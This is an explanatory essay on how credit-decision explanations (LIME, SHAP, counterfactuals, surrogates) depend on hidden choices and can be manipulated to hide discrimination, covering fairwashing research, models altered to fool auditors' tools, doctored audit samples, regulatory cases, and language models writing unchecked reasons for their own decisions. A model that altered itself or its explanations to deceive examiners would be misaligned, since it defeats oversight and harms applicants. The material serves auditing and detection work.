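A developer who uses LIME has to decide how far to vary the applicant's data. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with less than 14,000 dollars in their account, and an applicant has 4,000. If the simulated balances range only from 3,000 to 5,000, every simulated applicant is refused and the balance appears not to matter. If they range up to 20,000, the balance appears to matter a great deal. LIME is working as designed in both cases, because the range determines whether it measures the effect of small or large changes.

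A program that searches for the closest counterfactual needs a way to compare unlike things, such as dollars and years. Most researchers scale each input by how much it varies in the training data, which doesn't measure how hard it would be for the applicant to change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that one lender's data might therefore equate a year of employment with 5,000 dollars of income, while a competitor's data equate it with 10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either 8,000 dollars more income or one more year in her job. On the first lender's scale, the extra income equals 1.6 years, so that lender recommends another year of work. On the second lender's scale, it equals only 0.8 years, so that lender recommends a higher income.

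In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell already acknowledged that the right measure of distance depends on the case. They thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one.

Some methods also involve chance. LIME generates its simulated applicants at random, so it can give different reasons when run twice on the same case. A developer can reduce this problem by using more simulated applicants or by reporting how uncertain the result is. Bordt and colleagues mention research on principled ways to choose some of LIME's settings, but they also cite a review that fits 25 existing explanation methods into one framework, and most methods have their own settings.

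### The reference dataset

The choice of comparison group can reverse the order of the reasons in a SHAP explanation, just as it did for the scorecard. Suppose a lender calculates a score as 0.5 times income in thousands of dollars plus 2 times years in the current job. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 15 + 4 = 19, which is too low.

For a linear formula like this, each input's SHAP attribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the reference dataset.

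| Average income and years in the reference dataset | Attribution to income | Attribution to years employed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 3 | 0.5 × (30 − 50) = −10 | 2 × (2 − 3) = −2 | income |
| 31 and 8 | 0.5 × (30 − 31) = −0.5 | 2 × (2 − 8) = −12 | years employed |

The formula, her score and the refusal are the same in both rows, and both calculations are correct. But the letter gives low income as the reason in one case and too little time in her job in the other. If the letter doesn't state whom the lender compared her with, she cannot know that there is another correct answer.

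Sudjianto and Burakov found such a reversal in simulated credit records. One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the late payments counted most. Heavy credit use counted most when the comparison was with people who had passed despite more similar payment histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average. The researchers note that the mathematics behind SHAP provides no basis for choosing between the two groups.

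Lenders often compare applicants with someone close to ideal. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo say that lenders commonly use the highest or nearly the highest values among acceptable applicants. In the example above, the ideal might be an income of 100,000 dollars and 30 years in the job. Income would then get −35 and years employed −56, so a young applicant would learn that her main problem is having 28 years too few in the job. Nair and colleagues suggest that median values would arguably be more reasonable, and that comparing the applicant with the nearest point at which the lender would accept her would suit her best. But that point differs from person to person, which makes it harder to explain to many customers.

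The choice of comparison group can largely determine what an explanation shows about fairness. Under the rule that accepts only full-time workers, which lets in 80% of men and 40% of women, a woman who works part-time loses 80 points for her hours when SHAP compares her with men, but only 40 when it compares her with other women. If every woman worked part-time, a comparison among women would attribute nothing to hours, even though the lender would have refused them all because of their hours.

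*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues against comparing job candidates with the average candidate, because someone may then seem to suffer bias merely by differing from the average. The paper instead compares each candidate with the advantaged group, to test whether the decision would change if the employer treated the candidate as a member of that group. This comparison is better suited to a discrimination complaint. However, the method calculates its attributions from a simple model fitted to the hiring system's scores, so they may not be accurate for the system itself.

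A lender could remove much of the confusion by adding a phrase such as "compared with applicants who narrowly qualified". An examiner should also ask which reasons the other usual comparison groups would have produced.

### How much to show

Even a lender that has made all these choices well will not list every input in a letter. Barocas and colleagues examine explanations that highlight only a few inputs, including counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" in American refusal notices. Counterfactuals tend to highlight whatever is easiest to change, while principal reasons tend to highlight whatever counted most against the applicant. If a decision depended largely on something the applicant cannot change, such as her race, a counterfactual based on a change to her savings could hide this and leave her believing that the result had been under her control.

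Barocas and colleagues identify four unstated assumptions behind such explanations. One is that changing an input corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose the applicant with a score of 19 needs 25, and the lender tells her to raise her income from 30,000 to 42,000 dollars. She finds a new job at that salary, but her years of employment fall to zero, so her score is 21 and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed for two more years and received a raise to 34,000, she would have scored 17 + 8 = 25. The lender's advice was correct only if everything else stayed the same, and the lender didn't tell her that her time in the job also mattered.

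Another assumption is that the training data can show which changes are comparable, as in the example of the two lenders' scales. Applicants care about the money, time and effort that a change takes, and these vary from person to person. An applicant who can move to a better-paid job next week may prefer to raise her income. Another would need six months of exhausting work to get a raise, but would also qualify by staying in the same job for six months. A designer can easily exclude impossible advice, such as becoming younger. It is much harder to decide what is feasible for a parent, a carer or someone who is ill, and the lender usually decides without asking them.

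The third assumption is that the advice affects nothing else in the applicant's life. A woman who wants to change jobs for better health insurance would lose a lot by following advice to stay where she is. But a higher income would help her in many ways besides getting the loan, so it may be worth more effort than the lender calculates.

Finally, these explanations assume that the model will stay the same, that increasing a favourable factor always helps, and that the only possible results are acceptance and refusal. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if its model has changed. But even if the lender keeps that promise, an applicant who follows the advice may be offered a loan at an interest rate she would never accept, because she needed to make different changes to get a cheap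 one. The lender chooses which rate to base the advice on, and Barocas and colleagues warn that it might choose the most profitable one.

To give good advice, a lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, which few people would want a bank to collect. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on the applicant's life to respect her choices. The lender could instead offer several counterfactuals, or an online tool that lets her try out changes herself, as the American company Credit Karma does for credit scores. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest that the law could require lenders to give advice in the applicant's best interests, as lawyers must for their clients.

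### What developers and lenders want from an explanation

Weller distinguishes eight purposes of transparency. One is to let a developer see how a system works in order to improve it. Five others are to help users predict what the system will do, to help the public understand its strengths and limits, to let a person check and challenge a decision, to let an expert trace what went wrong, and to support safety testing. The remaining two, making users comfortable enough to keep using the system and getting them to do something, mainly benefit the deployer. For example, Amazon may explain why it recommends a product so that a customer will buy it.

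These purposes help explain how reasonable choices can produce poor explanations for applicants. A developer looking for faults may sensibly choose SHAP because it quickly shows which inputs a model uses across thousands of cases. If the lender then copies the highest attributions into its letters, it is using a debugging tool to help applicants check and challenge decisions. Applicants can then get a poor explanation without anyone trying to hide anything, because nobody chose the method for their purpose.

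Weller considers the first six purposes broadly good for society as long as the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding without hiding important details. Weller admits that faithfulness is hard to define precisely. By this standard, an accurate list of two reasons could still be unfaithful if it left out the reason that mattered most to the applicant.

### Good reasons to withhold details

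Lenders also have legitimate reasons for not disclosing everything. The most familiar is that applicants may game the model by changing what it measures without becoming more likely to repay. Weller uses a traffic example to show that giving everyone accurate information can make everyone worse off. Six cars each take 83 units of time to cross a road network. When all the drivers learn of an extra road, each chooses her own fastest route, the shared sections fill up, and every trip takes 92 units. Similarly, if every applicant inflated her balance, balances would stop predicting repayment, and the lender might have to tighten its rules for everyone.

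Rudin replies that if people can game a system, it was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. Weller considers this hard to achieve in practice. A lender would struggle to find inputs that nobody can manipulate, but some are much easier to manipulate than others. A lender has a fair case for not disclosing the exact day it checks balances, but a weak case for hiding how it uses length of employment, which is hard to fake if the lender checks with employers.

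Privacy is another reason, because a model can reveal information about the people in its training data. *SoK* (2023), an overview of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes an attack that reconstructed most of a private model's input examples from its outputs and explanations alone. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an attack published in 2024 that can reconstruct a random forest's training data exactly or almost exactly if the attacker has the complete model.

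Simple models seem to pose less of a privacy risk. Ferry (2023) found in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* that publishing a readable model leaks information about its training data. But readable models built by an exact search for the best one were often more compact, and leaked less, than equally accurate ones built step by step with shortcuts. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a single model with few rules reveals little, but many such models together can reveal far more. Privacy is therefore a better argument against publishing a random forest than against publishing a short scorecard.

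The third concern is security, since a competitor or fraudster might copy the model. An attacker can submit thousands of invented applications, record the answers and train an imitation. Explanations make this faster because a rule such as "we refuse everyone who earns less than 5,000 dollars" reveals the decision for a whole group at once. Online tools that let applicants try out changes carry the same risk. But an applicant who gets one letter about one loan learns very little about the model, so a lender could limit the number of queries and still give each applicant a full answer. None of these concerns requires the lender to hide which group it compared an applicant with.

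### What readable models settle and what they leave open

Rudin proposes to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one will do. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. It may also misdescribe how the model reaches its results. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race played a part in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Explanations of this kind can therefore lead people to accuse a system wrongly as well as to clear it wrongly.

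Her alternative to COMPAS predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of three rules applies: the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can object to it. With an opaque model, whether a defendant learned of this difference might depend on the explanation method.

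Rudin suggests two laws. The stronger one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are. She concedes that the ban could discourage companies from working on useful applications if it applied too broadly. Companies have little reason to do what either law requires voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for a model made of three short rules. Rudin therefore suggests paying developers a lump sum to create a readable model and then releasing it to the public.

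A published readable model would remove the need to choose a post-hoc method and its settings, because people could follow the actual calculation. But the developer would still select the inputs, and would often have many readable models of similar accuracy to choose from. An examiner might want to see the rejected models in case one treats women better, but releasing them all would increase the risk to privacy.

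Even when a model is easy to read, the main reason for a refusal can depend on the reference dataset. This happened with the formula that uses income and years employed, which is about as readable as a model can be. But if the applicant had the formula, she could work out for herself how a raise or another year of employment would affect the result.

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research on them when the provider and recipient of an explanation have conflicting interests. A year later, Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem with such models and recommended further study.

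*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) shows how a company can keep a readable model secret while giving accurate reasons for its decisions. Suppose one of a lender's rules is to refuse anyone with an income below 5,000 dollars. Instead of telling a refused applicant this rule, the lender tells her that it refuses people with an income below 5,000 dollars who are also 20 or younger. This is true but reveals less than the full rule. The method searches for extra conditions that fit the applicant and as few other people as possible.

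The researchers tested it on three credit datasets against simulated attackers who could each make 2,000 queries. On two datasets, attackers given these explanations generally needed more queries to copy the model than attackers given the actual rule or one with random conditions added. Sometimes the explanations barely helped them. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset. The reasons were also always true of the model, whereas LIME's rules wrongly covered 3% to 20% of the people the model would have accepted.

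Zhong and colleagues argue that without such protection, companies will keep using opaque models with unreliable explanations. They say applicants could still check their data, appeal, consider legal action or try to improve their position. But a 20-year-old who reads that the lender refuses people her age with low incomes may wait until she is 21, when it will refuse her again for the same reason. She may also suspect age discrimination in a rule that doesn't mention age. Two people refused under the same rule could receive different reasons, making it harder for them to discover that they were treated alike.

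It is also unclear whether such a letter would satisfy American law, which requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered. Zhong and colleagues reply that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or younger and one for everyone older, which would make age part of the rule without changing any decision. A court might well decide that this does not make age a reason for the refusal. The lender could avoid the problem by marking which conditions it had added, but this would reveal the original rule and remove the protection. The lender therefore has to decide whether the risk of someone copying its model justifies giving applicants a less useful letter.

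## How explanations are manipulated to make a system look fair

A lender can also make these choices to mislead. If it knows its model treats women badly, it can look for an explanation that does not show this, and the result may look just like an honest one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing* and define it as promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values. They imagine a company that fears an audit or angry customers and would rather change the explanations it gives than change its model.

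It can do this in at least three ways:

| What the provider does | What it needs to control | What others see | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows a flattering surrogate model | the surrogate and the figures published about it | a few readable rules that seem to treat men and women alike | the lender's real decisions differ from the rules, mostly at women's expense |
| selects a convenient counterfactual | the choice among several true explanations | a correct statement of what would have changed the decision | by the provider's own standard, a better explanation would have mentioned sex |
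| alters the model or the data | the model, or the records an examiner receives | reassuring results from a standard method | the results do not describe how the lender treats real applicants |

### A surrogate that treats women better than the model does

The lender's complicated model accepts 400 of the 500 men (80%) and 200 of the 500 women (40%). Suppose the lender publishes a short set of rules that make the same decisions, except that they also accept 100 of the women the model refused. The rules match the model for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 0.90, so the lender could truthfully announce that they reproduce 90% of its decisions. But the rules accept 300 women (60%), so they show a gap between men's and women's acceptance rates of 20 percentage points instead of 40.

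The same arithmetic works for any group. Let *p* be the disadvantaged group's share of all applicants and *F* the surrogate's fidelity. The surrogate and the model disagree about a share 1 − *F* of all applicants. The surrogate hides the most when every disagreement is a member of the group whom the model refused and the surrogate accepts. Those people make up (1 − *F*)/*p* of the group, so the group's acceptance rate appears higher by that amount. A surrogate with fidelity *F* can therefore hide a gap of up to

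(1 − *F*) / *p*.

With half the applicants women and a fidelity of 0.90, this is 0.10/0.5 = 0.20, the 20 points in the example. The limit rises quickly as the group gets smaller:

| Group's share of applicants | Fidelity 0.99 | Fidelity 0.95 | Fidelity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 20% | 5 points | 25 points | 50 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 50 points | 100 points |

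If only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were women and the model accepted 40 of them, a surrogate that accepted 40 more would show women doing as well as men, with a fidelity of 0.96. High fidelity therefore proves least about small minorities. (If the disadvantaged group is the majority, a surrogate can hide more by wrongly refusing members of the other group, so *p* should be the share of whichever group is smaller.)

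This is only what is arithmetically possible. A short list of rules cannot choose individually which people to misclassify, so how much a readable surrogate could hide in practice was an open question. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on 1994 US census data on income and on the records of offenders in Florida, where the task was to predict who would offend again within two years. On each dataset they trained a random forest and measured its demographic parity gap, between men and women in the census data and between racial groups in the Florida data.

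The researchers then imagined that a group of people had sued and demanded one explanation for all the decisions made about them. They looked for short rule lists that showed at most half the model's gap and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

| Data | Model's real gap | Gap shown by the surrogate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Recidivism | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

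The recidivism surrogate's predictions differ from the model's for a quarter of the people, and a careful examiner would probably reject it for that reason alone. The census surrogate is more worrying, because a company could present its 91% match with the model as a sign of quality. Its predictions differed from the model's for 9.2% of people, but hiding 7.2 points requires differences for at most 3.6%. Much of the remaining difference presumably came from reducing a random forest to a few rules, which an honest provider would also have to do.

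The researchers also ran a tool that ranks a model's inputs by their influence. Being male ranked second in the real census model but last in the surrogate. In the recidivism data, race fell from fifth to thirteenth. An examiner who ran such a tool only on the published rules would therefore find very little wrong.

Explanations of individual decisions were even easier to manipulate. The researchers picked 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable prediction from the census model and for whom the model showed a gap of more than 5 points among the people most similar to them. For every woman, they found rules that gave her the same result as the model and showed no gap among those similar people. For each of 285 Black defendants, they could at least halve the gap. Fidelity offers almost no protection against this, because for a single person it only measures whether the rules give her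 the decision she actually got. A refused woman would receive rules that correctly lead to her refusal and appear to treat men and women alike, and she would have no other cases to test them on.

### Whether a flattering surrogate survives new cases

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested whether such a surrogate would fail when applied to other people or after the lender updated its model. They used four datasets, several types of model and four standards of fairness. They first repeated the earlier result with logistic regression as the surrogate. Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% on census income, 96% on a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, 81% on the COMPAS data about Florida offenders and 90% on Taiwanese credit card customers.

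The credit card figure is less impressive than it looks because the models' demographic parity gap between men and women was only 2 or 3 points to begin with, which left little to hide. In the COMPAS data, where the gap was between 24 and 28 points, hiding half of it reduced fidelity considerably more. But the manipulated surrogates were generally not much less faithful than surrogates of the same type fitted without any attempt to hide the gap, so an examiner could not expect low fidelity to reveal the manipulation.

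The surrogates worked about as well on people whose data had not been used to build them. A lender could therefore prepare its rules for the customers who are suing now and reuse them for the next group. Many surrogates also matched other models. One that agreed with a neural network on 95% of the census cases agreed with three other types of model on 93% to 95%. Not every combination worked, but enough did that a lender might replace its model and keep the old explanation.

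Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that neither fidelity nor a change in fidelity is a reliable sign of manipulation. They suggest calculating the range of gaps across all the surrogates that reach a given fidelity. Suppose that, among all readable sets of rules that match the lender's model at least 90% of the time, some show a gap of 20 points and others 45. The gap in the published rules would then depend largely on which set the lender picked. The researchers found a wider range for the census data than for COMPAS, which fits their finding that the census gap was easier to hide.

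In the running example, reporting fidelity separately for men (100%) and women (80%) would reveal that the surrogate misrepresents some of the decisions about women. A list of the actual decisions would show the full gap between men and women.

### A counterfactual chosen for what it leaves out

A counterfactual explanation can be accurate and still mislead people. The same loan refusal often has many counterfactuals, and the lender has to send one, so choosing among them is not in itself dishonest. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, try to define when the choice becomes dishonest.

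An *explanation specification* consists of the model, the data, the explanation method, its settings and a rule for ranking the results and breaking ties. For a given applicant, it produces a list of candidate explanations ranked from best to worst. An explanation is *cherry-picked* if the provider returns any candidate other than the top-ranked one. This definition uses the provider's own ranking rule as the standard and assumes that the provider chose the rule before seeing the candidates.

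In their example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. Each row below describes a version of her that the lender would have accepted, and the last two columns give two ways of ranking these versions.

| Candidate | Income (euros) | Gender | Employment | Age | Changes (rank) | Distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 (1st) | 1.044 (2nd) |
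| e2 | 30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 (2nd) | 1.500 (4th) |
| e3 | 26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 (3rd) | 1.025 (1st) |
| e4 | 35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 (4th) | 1.470 (3rd) |
| e5 | 30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 (5th) | 1.803 (5th) |

Suppose the lender's rule is to prefer the fewest changes, with ties going to the candidate listed first. Then e1 wins, because it changes only her income and her gender. The lender does not want to send a letter that mentions gender, so it returns e3 and tells her that she would have got the loan with 1,000 euros more, a permanent job and one more year of age. That is true, but e3 ranks third under the lender's rule, so this is cherry-picking. (The paper's own text has the provider return e4 at this point, though the table shows that e4 changes gender too.)

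Now suppose an examiner asks the lender for its rule. Having looked at the candidates, the lender replies that it prefers the smallest distance from the applicant. To compute this, it rescales income and age so that the lowest value in the example becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A change of gender or of employment type counts as 1. It then squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

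- for e1, √(0.3² + 1²) = √1.09 ≈ 1.044
- for e3, √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = √1.05 ≈ 1.025

e3 now ranks first. The examiner can repeat the calculation and will find that the lender returned the best candidate. Distance is a common and respectable measure, and in this example it has the advantage of producing no ties. Hinns and colleagues call it *omittance* when a provider withholds the rule it used and discloses another that favours its choice. The lender's explanation is dishonest only because the lender chose e3 first and then picked a measure that favoured it, and neither the letter nor the calculation records that order.

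The lender could also have changed the ranking by choosing a different scale for age. Candidates e1 and e3 each change one of the two categories, which counts as 1 whether the change is becoming a man or finding a permanent job. Their order therefore depends on how a change of 3,000 euros for e1 compares with a change of 1,000 euros and a year for e3. A year counts as 0.2 because the ages in the example span five years. If it had counted as a third, the distance for e3 would have been about 1.06 and e1 would have come first again.

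The woman who receives e3 gets usable advice but no reason to suspect discrimination. She would have learned from candidate e1 that a man of her age in the same kind of job would get the loan with 28,000 euros. This would not prove that the lender treats men better, because 28,000 euros might have been enough for her as well, but she or her lawyer would have known to ask whether it was.

### Hiding the same thing without breaking the rule

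A lender can avoid cherry-picking, as Hinns and colleagues define it, by writing a specification that never mentions gender. Goethals and colleagues point out that some programs let the provider list the inputs that a counterfactual may change. If the provider leaves sex and other protected characteristics off the list, no counterfactual will reveal that they mattered. In the example, this would remove e1, e4 and e5, and the lender could still follow its rule exactly.

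There is an innocent reason to leave sex out of an explanation, since applicants don't want to be advised to change theirs. Hinns and colleagues say that their definition does not address whether a specification is itself fair, so it cannot settle whether this omission is fair. It is sensible to separate advising applicants from checking for discrimination. The advice can leave out sex, provided that the lender also tests whether changing only the applicant's sex would have altered the decision and keeps the result for an examiner.

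A provider can also exploit randomness in an explanation method. Goethals and colleagues note that if a method's answer varies from run to run, the provider can keep running it until it gets an explanation it likes. It can then publish its code, settings and random seed so that anyone who repeats the run gets the same explanation. This shows that the provider could have arrived at the explanation honestly, but not how many others it discarded. In experiments, Hinns and colleagues found that deliberate selection was often impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

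### A model prepared for inspection

With surrogates and counterfactuals, the provider chooses what to show, so an examiner may prefer to run LIME or SHAP on the lender's model herself. This is safer, but she can still get a false result if the lender has prepared the model for her test.

These explanation methods can be manipulated because they query the model about invented applicants, many of them unlike any real person. The model's decisions about these applicants don't affect the lender's business, because they never apply for a loan. A dishonest lender can therefore use a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats the invented ones fairly. The explanation method then accurately reports the model's behaviour on the invented applicants, which differs from how it treats real ones.

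*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that this is possible even when a model decides purely by race or gender. The experiments used data on Florida defendants and on crime in American communities, with models that decided by race, and data on German borrowers, with a model that decided by gender. After the alteration, LIME ranked an innocuous input as the most important one for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the German borrowers. SHAP was harder to fool. It stopped ranking race or gender first in 84% to 100% of cases when the alteration used one innocuous input, and in about 70% when it used two.

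The models altered to deceive LIME still made the same discriminatory decisions in every test case, but those altered to deceive SHAP did so in only 75% to 91% of cases. The models altered to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, so a lender would need to know or guess which method an examiner was going to use.

A simple count of these models' decisions would have exposed their bias. A lender that decides purely by gender accepts everyone of one sex and nobody of the other, so the two acceptance rates would differ by 100 percentage points. The experiment is a warning to people who rely on LIME or SHAP instead of making this comparison. It does not settle whether the subtler bias of a real credit model would be as easy to hide, although that bias would also be smaller.

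*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem to be widespread. It considers methods that measure how a model's output responds to very small changes in each input. Realistic cases usually fill only a thin slice of all possible combinations of inputs. Training fixes how a model behaves along that slice but not in other directions, and those other directions largely determine the explanation. Anders and colleagues prove that for any model there is another that gives identical results on all realistic cases but has almost any explanation one chooses.

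The theorem also limits how far the explanation can be from the one the provider wants. If realistic cases vary in *d* independent ways and the model has *D* inputs, the average squared error between explanations on a standard scale is at most *d*/*D*. For a photograph with thousands of pixels, this limit can be tiny. For a lender whose 20 inputs vary in, say, 15 independent ways, it is 0.75, which guarantees very little. The two models are equally accurate on any realistic test, so checking accuracy would not distinguish them.

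Popoola and Sheppard describe this result as proof that no post-hoc method of a certain broad class can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. That seems too strong. The theorem covers particular methods, and Anders and colleagues propose a modification that considers only the directions in which realistic cases vary. In their experiments, the modification made explanations much harder to manipulate.

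Altering a model can also make several explanation methods give misleading results at once. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, changed neural networks so that a chosen characteristic, such as gender, race or age, appeared unimportant, then checked the result with six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. In the census data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important inputs for about 3,800 people before the change and for almost nobody afterwards. The effect extended to people whose data was not used to make the change, and the networks lost little accuracy.

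The alteration had no consistent effect on fairness. The networks became fairer or less fair depending on the measure and the dataset, so an observer could not tell which had happened from the drop in gender's apparent importance. Some of these networks may really have stopped responding to gender and begun to rely on inputs that correlate with it. In that case the low attribution was correct, but the networks could still disadvantage women, as the rule that accepts only full-time workers can.

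Counterfactual explanations can be manipulated too. Goethals and colleagues cite work in which an altered model looked fair to an auditor but offered one group an easier route to a favourable decision after a slight change to their data.

### Data prepared for inspection

A lender that cannot or will not change its model may be able to manipulate the data instead. It can choose a favorable reference dataset for SHAP, and it can distort the acceptance rates themselves if the examiner must rely on the lender to report which applications it received.

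Suppose an examiner asks a lender for a sample of its decisions. The lender hands over the records of all 400 men it accepted and all 100 it refused, along with the 200 women it accepted but only 50 of the 300 it refused. Every record is genuine, and the acceptance rate in the sample is 80% for both sexes. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a malicious company could alter an audit dataset so that it appears to comply with standards such as disparate impact, the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and examines statistical tests that might expose the alteration. The simplest precaution is for the examiner to draw the sample herself from the complete list of applications.

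### Why a provider might do it

According to Goethals and colleagues, a provider may choose an explanation that goes against the recipient's interests in order to avoid liability, promote its beliefs or make money. Their scenarios are hypothetical, but most could easily apply to lending.

A company can use fairwashing to avoid liability, because a customer who sees no sign of discrimination has little reason to sue. It can also avoid liability by shifting blame. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars might attribute an accident to human error or outside circumstances and leave out a flaw in the car's design. Similarly, a lender could prefer explanations that point to a credit agency's data over those that point to its own threshold.

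The second motive, belief, can lead to discrimination even where the model is fair. For example, the department that writes the letters might not want older customers. It could tell a refused 30-year-old that she would qualify if she borrowed slightly less, and a refused 60-year-old that he would qualify if he doubled his income. Both statements are true, but the department could just as truthfully have suggested a large change to her and a small one to him. If she reapplies and he gives up, the lender's acceptance rates by age would not reveal the discrimination, since people who give up do not reapply. An examiner would have to compare the letters. Goethals and colleagues also imagine a campaigner for stricter immigration rules who attributes a model's predictions of successful integration to language skills and employment, and leaves out the influence of government support.

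Financial interests can influence even explanations that look harmless. A rejected job applicant might be told that she would have got an interview if her CV had included Python, and see an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation. The employer or recruitment platform then earns more from some explanations than from others. A bank could similarly advertise a debt consolidation loan next to an explanation it gives a customer. In health care, a hospital might favour explanations that lead to expensive treatment, while an insurer might favour those that lead to cheap treatment. Online platforms might show each user the explanation that best fits her existing opinions.

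Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that a provider might suppress an explanation for an unselfish reason, such as to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. But they doubt that a company without public authority should make that decision, and the person who receives the letter cannot tell this motive from a selfish one.

The methods also differ in how difficult and risky they are for the provider. Altering a model requires engineers and leaves code behind, and the department that writes the letters may not have the authority to order it. Publishing a surrogate puts a false description of the lender's policy on record. Choosing a convenient counterfactual requires no access to the model's code and produces a true explanation, and the lender can defend the choice because it had to pick one anyway. Goethals and colleagues point out that selecting among correct explanations may not be illegal. If lenders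 do manipulate explanations, this is probably the most common method.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

No court or regulator appears to have publicly established that a company deliberately manipulated an AI system's explanations to hide unfairness. Researchers ran the surrogate experiments and built the altered models using public datasets. Hinns and colleagues call cherry-picking a real and present risk, but the lenders in their paper are invented.

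The nearest known case involves people lying. In November 2023 the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, ordered Citi to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against credit card applicants the bank identified as Armenian American. The regulator said this went on from 2015 to 2021. Financial Planning's *Citi will pay $26M to settle CFPB claims of bias* reports that employees gave extra scrutiny to people whose surnames ended in "-ian" or "-yan", on the theory that they were more likely to commit fraud.

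American lenders must give applicants reasons for a refusal. According to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, some of the applicants Citi refused fully met the criteria for approval, so there was no lawful reason to put in the notice. Citi therefore invented reasons that made the refusals look like the applicants' own fault. Supervisors told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. Citi settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the CFPB ended its order in October 2025, after the bank had paid the penalty and made the required payments to customers.

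According to Reg Report's *Citibank ordered to pay nearly $26 million* (2023), the order required closer oversight of manual underwriting, in which staff make the decisions, so the case is not evidence about LIME, SHAP or surrogates. It is relevant because, if the regulator's account is right, employees of one of the largest American banks used legally required explanations to hide discrimination for years.

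A second case did involve an algorithm, but apparently no plan to deceive. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement with Massachusetts. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised for a certain product, and that Earnest sent rejected applicants inaccurate notices that kept them from understanding their creditworthiness. The office's settlement document adds that the notices were not specific enough and that the inputs to Earnest's algorithm had contributed to the unequal results.

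National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations* attributes the inaccurate reasons to limitations in the design of Earnest's system. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) reports that Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law, and settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation. Someone who receives one of these letters can't tell whether an inaccurate reason comes from a badly designed system or a deliberate lie. An examiner with many letters might notice whether the errors consistently favour the lender, but even a consistent pattern would not prove intent.

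The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that manipulation is rare. A letter that gives a convenient counterfactual is still true, so to prove dishonesty, someone would need the lender's internal records of the counterfactuals it discarded and the date it adopted its ranking rule. Few investigators have had a reason to ask for either. But a lender may have little need to manipulate its explanations, because American law allows it to name a reason without saying how or why that reason counted, and a vague letter carries less risk than a manipulated one.

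## When a language model explains its own decision

A lender could use a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead of building a credit model, and ask it to decide each application and give reasons. The woman with 4,000 dollars in her account might then read: "Although your income is steady, your savings are low for the amount you want to borrow." Employers can use the same kind of model to read CVs and write rejections.

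This letter is easier to read than a list of attributions, but its reasons are more text from the same process that produced the decision. LIME and SHAP instead run a model on altered versions of an application, so they measure its behavior, though imperfectly. A language model learns in training to write reasons that resemble human ones and that people rate highly. Those reasons may be correct, but their fluency isn't evidence that they are, because no step checks them against the calculations that led to the refusal.

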